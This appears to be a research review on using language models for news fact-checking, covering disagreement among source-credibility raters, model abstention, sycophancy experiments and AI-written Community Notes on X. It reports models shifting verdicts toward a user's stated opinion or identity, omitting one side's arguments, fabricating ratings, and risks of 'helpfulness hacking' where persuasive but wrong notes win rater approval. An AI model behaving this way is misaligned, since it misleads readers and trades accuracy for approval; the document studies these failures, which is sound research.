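A model can't agree fully with every organisation if they disagree with each other. Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023) compared six sets of expert ratings, together covering 11,520 sites, in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*. The correlations between pairs of sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Lin and colleagues conclude that experts generally agree on which sites are better, even though their criteria differ.

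Ratings can agree on the general ranking of sites and still differ widely on particular ones. The table gives four of the ratings for five outlets, on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The fact-checkers' ratings come from a study that covered only 60 sites, and those in the last column come from another research team.

| Outlet | Media Bias/Fact Check | Ad Fontes Media | Fact-checkers | Lasser and colleagues |
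|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | 0.83 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| *Chicago Tribune* | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| Fox News | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Raw Story | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| Common Dreams | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.38 |

Media Bias/Fact Check gives a good rating to Common Dreams, a left-leaning site, but the fact-checkers rate it very poorly. A model that calls the site reliable would be badly wrong by the fact-checkers' standard, even though it would agree with Media Bias/Fact Check. A cut-off can also turn a small difference in ratings into a disagreement. NewsGuard gave Fox News 57 out of 100 in 2022, just below the line for a reliable site, while the 0.61 it got from Ad Fontes would put it just above.

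Using one cut-off for every set of ratings can distort measures of a model's accuracy. If a researcher called every site below 0.60 unreliable, 80% of the sites that the fact-checkers rated would count as unreliable, but only 29% of those that Ad Fontes rated. Much of that gap comes from which sites each group chose to rate. A model that rates most sites as unreliable would therefore look accurate on the fact-checkers' list and inaccurate on the Ad Fontes list.

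The disagreement among experts also gives a rough standard for judging models. In 2023, *Large language models can rate news outlet credibility* reported a rank correlation of 0.54 between ChatGPT's ratings and those of human experts. This is towards the lower end of the range that Lin and colleagues found among sets of expert ratings, which had rank correlations of 0.32 to 0.90 with each other. The comparison is only approximate because the two studies rated different collections of sites.

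To reduce the influence of any one organisation, Lin and colleagues combined the ratings into a single score, filling in missing ratings with statistical estimates. The score captures about 68% of the variation in the ratings. Scoring a model against it would be fairer than using one organisation's ratings, but would hide the cases where experts differ. A test of preference training should report those cases separately. If a model moved closer to the experts only on sites where they agree, it would probably have become more accurate. If it moved towards NewsGuard and away from the fact-checkers on sites like Common Dreams, it would have adopted NewsGuard's standard over theirs.

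### Declining to judge

Models sometimes give no verdict, which can distort their scores. *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (Yang and Menczer, 2024), a later version of the work on ChatGPT, audited eight models from OpenAI, Google and Meta. The models could rate most of the outlets, but larger ones more often refused because they lacked information. *Evaluating Credibility and Political Bias in LLMs for News Outlets in Bangladesh* (Prama and Islam) found the same with nine models and the country's 20 most popular outlets. The smaller models were more likely to make something up.

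Suppose a large model rates only the 60 best-known outlets out of 100 and gets 54 right, while a small model rates all 100 and gets 75 right. The large model's accuracy is 90% and the small model's is 75%. But if the small model also got 54 of the 60 best-known outlets right, the two are equally accurate on the outlets they both rated, and the large model scores higher only because it didn't rate the harder ones. Leaving those unrated may still be better if a wrong rating does more harm than no rating.

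DeVerna and colleagues put PolitiFact's fact-check summaries in the prompt and told models to answer "not enough information" if none was relevant, which let them test whether models abstain at the right times. The models gave a verdict on about 90% of claims and abstained on the rest. The right summary was missing for only about 3% of claims, so at least seven in ten abstentions must have come when the prompt included the right summary. Models also often gave a verdict when the right summary was missing.

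Models did, however, abstain almost twice as often on "pants on fire" claims, for which the right summary was missing more often. But a newsroom that sent only the abstentions to a human fact-checker would waste much of that person's time and miss many claims that needed checking.

Preference training could plausibly make models abstain more or less often. Hosking and colleagues found that raters dislike refusals, but InstructGPT's raters rewarded hedging after OpenAI told them to value humility. Only a comparison of matched checkpoints with and without preference training could show which effect is stronger on disputed claims.

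## Experiments with users who state a view and readers who see a verdict

In the comparisons with fact-checkers and news raters, models received only a claim or a homepage. Ordinary users often also say what they think of the claim or reveal something about themselves. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to shift its answer toward the view a user states or implies, and many researchers trace it to preference training.

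### Measuring the shift

The simplest test is to ask a model each question twice, once alone and once with the user's opinion, and count the answers that change. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, ran a fuller version with 14 open models and about 42,000 factual questions. They asked each question in three ways: alone, with the right answer as the user's opinion, and with a wrong answer as the user's opinion. The table gives the share of answers that changed, averaged over nine topics.

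| Answer to the question alone | User's opinion | Change | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Becomes wrong | 19.5% |
| Wrong | Right | Becomes right | 52.8% |
| Right | Right | Becomes wrong | 4.5% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Becomes right | 9.6% |

Only the first row clearly shows harmful sycophancy. In the second row, following the user made the answers better. The last two rows can't show agreement, because the model's answer differed from the user's. Some answers must therefore change simply because the prompt did. A study that counted every change would mix all of these together.

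The wording of the opinion also affected accuracy. The models answered 57% of the questions correctly without an opinion, but only 28% when the prompt said "We think the answer is X" and asked what "we" think. This drop probably overstates the problem, since repeating X is a correct reply to that question, and the researchers acknowledge that the wording may change the task. The next most harmful wording attributed the wrong answer to an unnamed expert and lowered accuracy by 16 points. Larger models abandoned right answers less often, but were no better at correcting their own mistakes when the user was also wrong.

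These rates need an answer key, which a contested claim doesn't have. A researcher can instead compare the model's verdicts on a headline when the user calls it misleading and when the user calls it fair. The difference shows how much the user's stated view changes the verdict, but not how much it should.

### From biased ratings to a biased model

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) linked sycophancy to preference data in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They found that both people and reward models rate answers higher when they affirm the user, according to the summary by Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*.

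*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, by Shapira, Benade and Procaccia (2026), concerns what optimisation does with such a bias. The exact solution of the RLHF objective shows how the amplification can work. Suppose a user states a false belief, and let p be the share of the model's answers that agree with it. Differentiating the solution with respect to the optimisation pressure β gives

$$\frac{dp}{d\beta} = p(1-p)\left(\bar r_{\text{agree}} - \bar r_{\text{correct}}\right)$$

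The two averages are the mean reward of answers that agree with the user and the mean reward of answers that correct the user, with each answer weighted by how often the model gives it at that β. Agreement therefore grows whenever agreeing answers have the higher average, as long as the model sometimes gives both kinds of answer.

Even a very small bias toward agreement can make a model agree with a false belief much more often. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 0.1 more than every correction, which corresponds to raters preferring the agreeing answer 52.5% of the time. A model that agreed with the false belief 20% of the time before training would then agree 40% of the time at β = 10 and 65% at β = 20.

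Harder optimisation doesn't always make sycophancy worse, because at high β the best-scoring answer matters more than the average. If most corrections are blunt and score badly, but a few tactful ones score higher than any agreeing answer, training will first increase agreement and then reduce it. Raters who reward a well-explained correction could therefore prevent sycophancy even if they dislike most corrections.

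A bias toward agreeing with the user can arise even if raters don't enjoy flattery, because they may share the user's mistake or be unable to check it. If users are right in most training prompts, responses that agree with them will usually be accurate, so a reward model that can't check the facts may learn to reward agreement itself. On a contested claim, the bias would depend partly on how many raters shared the user's view.

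The public reward models that Shapira, Benade and Procaccia tested scored the correction higher than agreement on most prompts, but they scored agreement higher on a large minority. The theory therefore doesn't predict that preference training makes a model more sycophantic on every question.

### What users say and who they are

Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) separated a user's stated opinion from the user's identity in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*. They used GPT-4.1 to generate 450 policy dilemmas and a short news item for each, with evidence for both sides. Thirteen finished models commented on the items under four conditions. The prompt contained either the news item alone or the item with a description of the user's political type, a first-person opinion that gave no clue to the user's identity, or both a description and an opinion. Three language models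 scored the comments from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right).

All 13 models shifted toward the side the user's identity suggested, even though the user had expressed no view. The models that shifted most in response to identity tended to shift least in response to opinions. The table gives the distance between the rightward and leftward shifts for three of the 13 models.

| Model | Identity only | Opinion only |
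|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 15.8 | −5.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.6 | 10.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 4.0 | 8.3 |

The negative figure means Kimi moved against the opinion it was given, perhaps because it offered counterarguments. Across the 13 models, the rank correlation between the two kinds of shift was −0.76. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to −0.9, but a test that used only stated opinions would clearly miss much of the effect of identity.

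Giving both signals moved the models by an average of 3.8 to 7.1 points, depending on the model, which was less than the 6.6 to 10.5 points from adding the separate effects. The user's identity sometimes outweighed their stated view. When a user described as a Committed Conservative argued for the left-leaning position, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B moved almost seven points to the right.

The comments also became more one-sided. Without information about the user, 9% of them left out one side's facts or arguments. The share rose to 20% with the user's identity, 28% with the user's opinion and 39% with both. In a fact-check, such omissions could be worse than an obvious lean, because readers can't see what is missing.

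The instructions may account for some of the response to identity. The prompt told the model that it was writing an analysis for a user with the given background, which could reasonably be read as a request to tailor the answer. The scoring was also imprecise, since the average of the judges' scores correlated with human ratings at only 0.63 on 100 comments written with both signals. The test measured political commentary, so it doesn't show whether the same models would change their verdict on a factual claim.

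### Uncertainty and the pull of any source

A model may also switch to a user's answer because it wasn't sure of its own. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this with seven models and multiple-choice questions on medicine, economics and business. They first asked each question 100 times, or 50 times for GPT-5.4, and counted a model as certain if it always chose the same answer. In a separate conversation, they let the model answer and then had the user suggest a new option, which was always wrong. The table shows how often the models switched to it, averaged across the seven.

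| Questions | All | Model certain | Model uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 31.3% | 29.0% | 39.6% |
| Medical treatment | 26.6% | 24.5% | 35.1% |
| Economics | 12.6% | 10.1% | 37.6% |
| Business | 19.2% | 16.2% | 29.9% |

Uncertainty made a large difference for some models. On economics questions, Llama 3.3 70B switched 7% of the time when certain and 77% when uncertain. But excluding the uncertain questions lowered the average switching rates by only two or three percentage points, so uncertainty explains little of the switching overall.

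When a model is certain of its answer but still switches, Guo and colleagues attribute the switch to alignment. They tested no pretrained models, so this is an assumption. Preference training may also produce some of that certainty, since harder optimisation makes a model's answers less varied. It could therefore make a model harder to sway by reducing its uncertainty, and easier to sway by rewarding agreement.

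On this evidence, users will probably influence a model most on contested claims, if those are the claims on which its own verdict varies. An unsure fact-checker should listen to someone who knows more, so this influence isn't necessarily a fault. But the users in this experiment suggested a random wrong option without support, which is a poor reason to change a verdict.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad argue that sycophancy is part of a general tendency to accept claims in the prompt. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 on exam questions. The prompt included an answer that contradicted the model's own and attributed it to the user or to another source. The suggested answer was right in half the cases. Opus 5 adopted the user's answer least often, 21% of the time, but it also adopted a reliable source's answer least often, 27% of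 the time. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%.

The models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party. But when the user and a more trustworthy source suggested different wrong answers, models that changed their answers usually switched to the source's.

The researchers also told models either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. This made little difference, which they take as evidence against approval-seeking. It is weaker evidence against preference training as the cause, because a model rewarded for agreeing with users could have learned to accept claims regardless of who reads its answer. Both prompts also said that only factual correctness counted, which may have discouraged any attempt to please.

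The strongest evidence that sycophancy and acceptance of reliable corrections share a mechanism comes from altering two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Shapira and colleagues identified 1,000 weights in each that supported sycophantic answers and set them to zero. The models then gave way to users less often, but also accepted fewer corrections from experts, reference works and search tools. Their general abilities barely changed. When the researchers repeated the selection using only examples with reliable sources, about a third of the weights were the same, compared with 70–85% when they repeated the original selection with new examples. This suggests that the two behaviours rely on some of the same weights, but not all.

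This matters for fact-checking because GPT-4o judged PolitiFact claims far more accurately when it could search the web. A developer who reduced sycophancy by making a model less likely to change its answers could lose some of that gain. A test of sycophancy on contested claims should therefore also check whether the model still changes its verdict when the user supplies a good source.

### How much a user's view should count

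*BASIL*, by Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), uses Bayes' rule to judge whether a model has changed its estimate by the right amount. Suppose a model gives a 40% chance that a headline is misleading. It also estimates that a certain piece of evidence would turn up 60% of the time if the headline were misleading and 20% of the time if it weren't. Once the model sees that evidence, its estimate should be

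$$\frac{0.4\times0.6}{0.4\times0.6+0.6\times0.2}\approx 67\%$$

If the model instead estimates 80%, it has updated too much, and if it estimates 50%, it has updated too little. This standard doesn't require known correct answers, so the researchers could apply it to moral judgements as well as to predictions about conversations and cultural norms. It tests only whether a model's estimates are consistent with one another, and consistent estimates could all be wrong.

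The researchers asked for each estimate with no opinion in the prompt, with a named third party's opinion, and with the user's opinion. All six models moved their estimates further in response to the user's opinion than to the third party's. For GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, the extra shift was small, enough to move an estimate from 50% to about 52%. For the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, the extra shift would move an estimate from 50% to 76%, or to 59% when the researchers sampled several estimates for each question.

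Agreeing with the user usually took the model further from the Bayesian answer if it had already updated too much without the user's opinion, and closer if it had updated too little. For GPT-4o mini, these effects nearly cancelled out. Atwell and colleagues don't count the improvements as better reasoning, because they came from agreeing with the user.

But their Bayesian answer gives the user's opinion no weight, which is too strict if users know something. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that a headline is misleading, and the user says it isn't. If users say this about 70% of fair headlines and 50% of misleading ones, the model should lower its estimate to about 52%. Lowering it to 10% would make sense only if users were more than 13 times as likely to say this about a fair headline as about a misleading one.

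That calculation assumes that the user and the model mean the same thing by "misleading". If the user applies the word only to false statements, their view is mainly evidence of how they define the word. The model could then answer that the headline is not misleading by the user's definition but is misleading by a stricter standard, without changing its estimate of any fact.

BASIL also includes a small experiment with preference training. Atwell and colleagues used DPO to train Llama 3.2 1B on pairs of estimates, where the preferred estimate was the one closer to the Bayesian answer. Before training, the extra push from the user's opinion was enough to move an estimate from 50% to 76%. After training, it was enough to move it from 50% to 60%. Preference training can therefore reduce sycophancy when the pairs reward something other than pleasing a person. However, the experiment used a very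 small model and trained it on the same tasks as the test, so it doesn't show that the improvement would carry over to fact-checking.

### Whether a verdict helps the reader

Even if a model doesn't change its verdict to match the user's view, that verdict may not help people tell true news from false. Experiments on this question use finished models and don't compare checkpoints, so they test verdicts and how readers see them, not the effects of preference training.

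Some of the researchers who tested models against PolitiFact also ran a preregistered experiment with 2,159 Americans. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed every participant the same 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it. Within each group, some saw no fact-checks, some saw ones written by people, some saw ChatGPT's, and some could click to see ChatGPT's.

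ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, labeled 18 of the 20 false headlines as false, but it didn't improve participants' discernment, the study's main measure. Discernment is the share of true headlines participants believed minus the share of false headlines they believed. It fell by 4.5 points among those who had to see ChatGPT's answers and by 0.3 points among those who could choose whether to see them, though neither change was statistically significant. Fact-checks written by people raised discernment by 18 points.

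The table breaks down how the results for participants who had to see ChatGPT's answers differed from those for participants who saw no fact-checks. Changes are in percentage points, and a dash means that the researchers report no significant change.

| Headline | ChatGPT's answer | Number | Change in belief | Change in willingness to share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 3 | – | +11.1 |
| True | Unsure | 13 | – | – |
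| True | False | 4 | −12.8 | – |
| False | Unsure | 2 | +9.1 | +9.8 |
| False | False | 18 | – | – |

ChatGPT had a 90% success rate on false headlines, but most of the benefit from human fact-checks came from true ones, where belief rose by almost 16 points. Belief in false headlines hardly changed. ChatGPT confirmed only three true headlines, so it had little chance to produce the same benefit.

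The model's mistakes account for about 3.5 points of the small, 4.5-point fall in discernment. It wrongly called four of the 20 true headlines false, which lowered average belief in true headlines by about 2.6 points. It answered "unsure" on two of the 20 false headlines, which raised average belief in false headlines by about 0.9 points.

ChatGPT was unsure about 15 headlines, 13 of them true, but belief rose significantly only for the two false ones. Readers may have taken "unsure" as mild support because ChatGPT called so many other headlines false. That would have been reasonable, since most of the headlines it was unsure about were true, but participants did not do so consistently. With only two false headlines, something particular to them could also explain the result.

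These findings leave it unclear whether preference training should encourage more definite verdicts. Raters tend to like assertive answers, and a definite "true" would have helped readers of the 13 true headlines that ChatGPT labeled "unsure". But a wrong "false" did more harm than an "unsure", and prompts that forced ChatGPT to choose between "true" and "false" didn't improve its overall accuracy.

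Participants who chose to see ChatGPT's answers were more willing to share both true and false headlines, and more likely to believe false ones, even when ChatGPT correctly called them false. This doesn't show that the answers caused those beliefs, because participants may have chosen to see answers about headlines they already found plausible.

### Credibility labels and partisan chatbots

In *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*, Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025) tested credibility labels by asking 1,000 people to rate 21 political headlines for accuracy and shareability from 0 to 10. One group saw ChatGPT's assessment, which ranged from "accurate" to "inaccurate". Others saw GroundNews's political bias labels or the same labels reversed. A control group saw no labels.

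Participants' ratings followed ChatGPT's labels closely, and its influence varied less with readers' politics than GroundNews's did. But the study's title overstates the result. GroundNews labels raised accuracy ratings the most on average, while ChatGPT's assessments raised willingness to share the most. Hoq and colleagues report that all the feedback raised accuracy ratings above the control group's. That would include the reversed labels, so any label may make a headline look more credible.

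The experiment shows that an AI label can influence how accurate readers think a headline is. It does not show that the label improves their judgment, because the researchers did not compare readers' ratings with whether the headlines were true. If ChatGPT's labels were wrong, readers who followed them closely would have misjudged the headlines.

*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) describes the most recent experiment, in which readers could question the chatbot. The researchers built a left-leaning and a right-leaning version of GPT-5.1, each told to reflect its side's principles and limited to that side's news outlets when searching the web. Across two studies, 705 Americans rated their trust in headlines, discussed the headlines with a chatbot and rated their trust again. In the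 first study everyone used both versions, and in the second they chose one.

Trust in true headlines rose and trust in false ones fell, even when the chatbot's politics differed from the participant's. The mismatch mattered only for true headlines from the other side of politics, where a chatbot that participants saw as politically distant raised trust less than one they saw as moderate. Participants also changed their ratings when the chatbot was wrong or reached no conclusion, as they had with ChatGPT in the earlier experiment.

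These results are more encouraging than those from GPT-3.5, but the experiments differ in too many ways to say why. The newer model could search, cite sources and answer follow-up questions. Participants also rated each headline before and after using the model, so some of the change may come from being asked twice or from guessing what the researchers expected. The political slant came from instructions and a restricted list of sources, so the experiment doesn't show how readers would respond to a slant learned in preference training.

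When readers write their own questions, sycophancy could again affect the answers. A participant who asked whether a story was fake might have got a different answer from one who asked whether it was true. In the experiment with ChatGPT's fact-checks, everyone saw the same text, so a reader's opinion could change how they interpreted the verdict but not the verdict itself.

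## Field evidence from AI-written Community Notes

In the Community Notes programme on X (formerly Twitter), contributors write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and other contributors rate the notes. An algorithm uses these ratings to decide which notes everyone sees. Since September 2025, X has let AI systems write notes too, but only people can rate them.

The result is a large public record of human feedback on fact-checks. It can help show whether such feedback improves fact-checking, but not whether training in general conduct also improves it.

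### How X scores a note

A simple vote would favour notes that appeal to the larger group of raters. The programme, then called Birdwatch, first recommended notes when 84% of their ratings were "helpful", a rule that organised groups could exploit. *Birdwatch*, a 2022 paper by Wojcik, Hilgard and six colleagues, all of whom worked at Twitter, describes the method that replaced this rule.

The method predicts the rating that rater u gives note n, where 1 means "helpful" and 0 means "not helpful":

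$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here μ is how readily contributors as a whole call notes helpful, and i_u is how lenient this rater is. The rater's viewpoint is f_u and the note's slant is f_n, so their product is positive when the two match and negative when they clash. The remaining term, i_n, is how helpful people find the note after the algorithm adjusts for leniency and viewpoint, and X uses it as the note's score.

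The algorithm finds the values of all these terms that best reproduce the recorded ratings. The resulting viewpoints line up closely with left and right, even though the raters' politics are not among its inputs.

Suppose two groups of raters are equally lenient, one with a viewpoint of +1 and the other with a viewpoint of −1, and the general level is 0.3. A partisan note attracts 90 raters from the first group and 10 from the second, while a broader note attracts 50 from each.

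| | Partisan note | Broader note |
|---|---|---|
| "Helpful" ratings in the first group | 90% | 80% |
| "Helpful" ratings in the second group | 10% | 70% |
| "Helpful" ratings overall | 82% | 75% |
| Note's slant (f_n) | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Note's own effect (i_n) | 0.20 | 0.45 |

The partisan note's predicted ratings are 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.9 in the first group and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.4 = 0.1 in the second, which match the data. It is more popular overall, but its score is less than half the broader note's because the two groups count equally, however many people from each rate it. *Customized large language models can outperform Community Notes in correcting misinformation* (Zhou, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) reports that X's suggested threshold for showing a note is 0.4, so only the broader note would appear.

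An ordinary reward model fitted to the pooled ratings would score the partisan note higher. The viewpoint term corrects for one kind of hidden context, the kind that makes the same raters disagree repeatedly.

### Training models on the ratings

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposes training models on these ratings, a method it calls reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF). A reward model would predict how different types of users would rate a draft note, and the reward would be the note effect calculated from those predicted ratings. In the example above, the broader note would earn 0.45 and the partisan one 0.20.

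A model trained only to maximise this score might settle on a bland, inoffensive style, so Li and colleagues suggest also rewarding notes that try something new. They also warn of "helpfulness hacking", in which a model learns to write persuasive notes that are wrong. The formula has no term for accuracy. If 80% of both groups rated a false note helpful, it would score 0.5 and beat both notes in the table, even if the partisan note were the only correct one.

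The 2025 paper is only a proposal, and three of its nine authors worked for X Community Notes. X has since trained models on Community Notes data, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). All six authors work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. Their system, the Community Writer, drafts notes with Grok 4.20 and with CN Grok, a custom version with extra training on what raters had previously found helpful. Another customised Grok model predicts whether each draft will earn "helpful" status and rejects those that probably won't.

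X has therefore carried out something like the proposal, but it's unclear how closely X followed it. Miller and colleagues don't say whether they used reinforcement learning or whether the note effect served as the reward. They also evaluate the two writing models only as parts of the whole system, so their results don't show whether the extra training helped.

X may have the data for a rough comparison, because the Community Writer could submit a Grok 4.20 note alongside CN Grok's on a random 10% of posts. But the two models get different prompts, which would make any difference hard to interpret. Outsiders would have trouble repeating the training, since X's rules forbid using its API or posts to train foundation models.

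### How often AI notes succeed

The first field test used models without such training. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) built an AI writer in which Grok 4 Fast searched the web and X, and GPT-5 mini decided whether a post needed a note and, if so, wrote it. Both researchers work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but they contributed to the RLCF proposal and thank three members of X's team for discussions. Between November 2025 and January 2026, their system published 1,614 notes, which they compared with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts.

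*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues at the University of Washington, 2026) reports success rates for notes across X from February to early May 2026. The table shows the share of notes that reached "helpful" status in each study.

| Comparison | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Li and Bakker, all ratings | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Li and Bakker, only people who rated every note on the post | 2.4% | 1.9% |
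| De and colleagues, notes across X | 14.1% | 9.0% |

AI notes probably do worse in the first row because they arrived later. An AI writer could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, and on posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. The median AI note received 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the median human note. The algorithm also applies a fixed penalty that pulls every score towards zero, and a note needs many ratings to overcome it.

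Suppose the penalty has the same weight as five extra ratings that put the note's effect at zero. If two notes would each score 0.45 on their ratings alone, one with 51 ratings would score 0.45 × 51/56 ≈ 0.41, and one with 22 would score 0.45 × 22/27 ≈ 0.37. With a threshold of 0.4, X would show only the first, though raters liked both equally.

Li and Bakker therefore recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. Few notes reach the threshold with so few ratings, and the difference in the second row isn't statistically significant. But AI notes had a significantly higher average score, at 0.21 compared with 0.18 for human notes. People who rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post gave them the same rating 71% of the time. In the other cases, they preferred the AI note 54% of the time, which is a small advantage.

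The last row compares notes on different posts. Human contributors can write about any post, including those few people see, while AI writers choose from posts that users have flagged. X also sets each AI writer's daily limit based on its record. A writer whose notes succeed 10% of the time, after subtracting failures, may publish 50 a day, and one at 20% may publish 500, so successful AI writers count for more in the average.

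The Community Writer's success rate depends on which posts and drafts it selects, as well as on its writing. In June 2026, it drafted notes for 76,787 posts from X's largest feed of candidates, submitted notes on 8,981 of them and earned "helpful" status on 946. It also deletes notes that seem likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings.

That selection makes good use of raters' time. According to Miller and colleagues, the Community Writer produced 52% of the notes that reached "helpful" status that month while using 22% of all ratings. The R Street Institute (2026), a think tank outside the company, calculates that AI writers needed 304 ratings per successful note, compared with 908 for human writers.

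AI notes may also cover posts that human contributors miss. Of the posts with a helpful note, 42% had notes only from AI writers. Miller and colleagues take this to mean that human contributors saw the AI note and felt no need to add another, but some may never have seen the post.

### What raters liked about AI notes

Raters can attach tags to explain a rating. The table shows how often they used some of these tags on posts with both kinds of note. The first row covers ratings of "helpful" or "somewhat helpful", and the others cover "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful".

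| Tag | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Good sources | 58.2% | 51.2% |
| Argumentative or biased | 15.4% | 22.3% |
| Opinion or speculation | 22.4% | 26.7% |
| Incorrect | 24.0% | 22.6% |
| Note not needed | 36.6% | 25.7% |

Raters preferred the AI notes' sources and tone but called AI notes incorrect about as often as human ones. A model can evidently gain approval on this system without seeming more accurate. These ratings are only opinions, and Li and Bakker did not have the notes checked independently.

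On a scale of source quality that Lin and colleagues built from six sets of expert ratings, the AI writer's sources averaged 0.79 and the human writers' sources averaged 0.75. The scale covered only 60% of the AI writer's links and 42% of the human writers' links, and the human writers cited posts on X far more often. Better sources make a note more likely to be accurate, but a note can still misreport them.

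The "not needed" tag points to a weakness in judgement. The AI writer often took jokes, satire or opinions literally and corrected them. Before writing, it checked whether each post was likely to mislead anyone, and it declined to write notes on 29% of posts because they were not, but it evidently failed to screen out many others.

Li and Bakker conclude that AI notes do better than human ones across the political spectrum. But with ratings scored from 0 to 1, their regression estimates an advantage of about 0.10 among neutral and left-leaning raters and only 0.01 among right-leaning ones. When the regression treats viewpoint as a continuous scale, AI notes score lower than human ones among raters further to the right. The AI writer relied more on outlets such as Reuters and the BBC, which some of those raters may distrust, but the study didn't test that explanation.

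### How feedback changes a note

X also uses feedback to revise individual notes. In February 2026, it introduced Collaborative Notes. Grok writes a draft, contributors rate it and suggest changes, and Grok then either writes a new version or leaves the draft as it is. This is not preference training, because the suggestions become part of the model's input and don't change its weights.

De and colleagues analysed all 19,146 versions written up to 5 May 2026, on 10,600 posts, along with 211,850 ratings and suggestions. They used language models to sort the suggestions and decide whether Grok had adopted each one. About 40% of suggestions disputed a claim, 21% concerned whether the post needed a note, and 16% asked for more context. Grok adopted 38% of the suggestions that criticised a source and 31% of those about editing, but only 1% of those that expressed a value judgement. Almost half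 of all suggestions contained neither a link nor a checkable claim.

The last version of a note scored higher on average than the first. De and colleagues credit human feedback, but some of the rise could have happened without it. Grok replaces a version more readily if raters have rejected it. Some of those versions will have scored low by chance, and their replacements would tend to score higher even if they were no better. The lowest-scoring drafts improved most, which fits both this explanation and the researchers' own, that weak drafts have more room to improve.

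The raters also changed. Only 41% of the people who rated a first version also rated the second. Showing an unchanged draft to new raters would reveal how much of the gain comes from the revisions.

The study didn't measure accuracy, so even a real gain in score would not necessarily mean that the notes became more accurate. Among 285 revisions that adopted at least one suggestion, the score rose by about 0.085 when the revision responded to a disputed claim and by about 0.081 when it responded to formatting advice. Suggestions that included evidence did not lead to significantly larger gains than those that didn't. Raters may have rewarded corrected facts in some cases and tidier writing in others.

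Only 1.8% of Collaborative Notes reached "helpful" status. The median note had five raters, the minimum for a score, compared with 12 for notes written by AI alone and 23 for human notes. But 76.5% of the posts these Collaborative Notes covered had no other note, so some may have been harder or less visible cases.

### Notes judged by fact-checkers

Zhou and colleagues asked professionals to judge AI corrections. They built MUSE, which gives GPT-4 web pages from publishers that Media Bias/Fact Check rates as factual and not strongly biased, along with descriptions of any images. MUSE customises GPT-4 through search and prompting, without extra training.

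Ten people with fact-checking experience compared MUSE's responses with Community Notes on the same posts, without knowing who or what wrote each one. The researchers let MUSE use only pages published before the post it was checking, so it could not copy later fact-checks.

| Response | Overall quality out of 10 | Fully accurate explanation |
|---|---|---|
| MUSE | 8.1 | 70% |
| Highly rated human notes | 6.3 | 55% |
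| GPT-4 alone | 5.9 | 47% |
| Average human notes | 5.2 | 37% |

MUSE scored 29% higher than the highly rated notes and 37% higher than GPT-4 alone. As with the PolitiFact claims, a finished model improved greatly once it had evidence. The experts' scores are somewhat uncertain because their agreement was only moderate on overall quality and fair on several other measures, including some related to accuracy.

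Highly rated notes had fully accurate explanations more often than average ones, so a model trained on Community Notes ratings could learn something about accuracy from agreement across viewpoints. But the experts found some fault with 45% of the explanations in highly rated notes, and a model trained to imitate those notes could learn the faults too. Miller and colleagues cite a more favourable study, in which 97% of the notes examined on Covid-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. Vaccine claims have plenty of authoritative sources, so accuracy may be lower on other topics. The two studies may also have used different standards. Zhou and colleagues took their notes from 2021 to 2023 and counted any score of at least 0.35 as high, so their highly rated notes included some that X would not have shown.

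Professional fact-checkers interviewed for *Fact-checking at a crossroads* (2026) had similarly mixed views of community systems. They thought such systems could cover more claims than professionals can, but worried about uneven quality, bias and slow publication.

### Who chooses to rate

The scores also depend on who rates the notes. Wojcik and colleagues report that most early ratings were for notes that people came across in ordinary use of Twitter, so an account's followers were more likely to rate notes on its posts. They also cite research suggesting that contributors tended to rate content from the other side of politics rather than their own.

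In the worked example, ten people represent everyone in the second group. If those ten rated the partisan note because it annoyed them, while others in the group who found it useful scrolled past, its score is too low. The viewpoint term can't correct this because people who don't rate leave no data. A model trained on the scores would partly learn to avoid provoking people into rating.

Organised groups can exploit this too. The *Columbia Journalism Review* describes a Telegram channel called Shadow of Ezra that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note on one of its posts as unhelpful. The note had earned "helpful" status within about three hours and lost it after about a day. The timing doesn't prove that the campaign caused the change, but the Tow Center for Digital Journalism, a research centre at Columbia University, found at least twenty other such appeals from that channel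 and another. A model trained on the ratings could learn from these campaigns unless its developers detected them.

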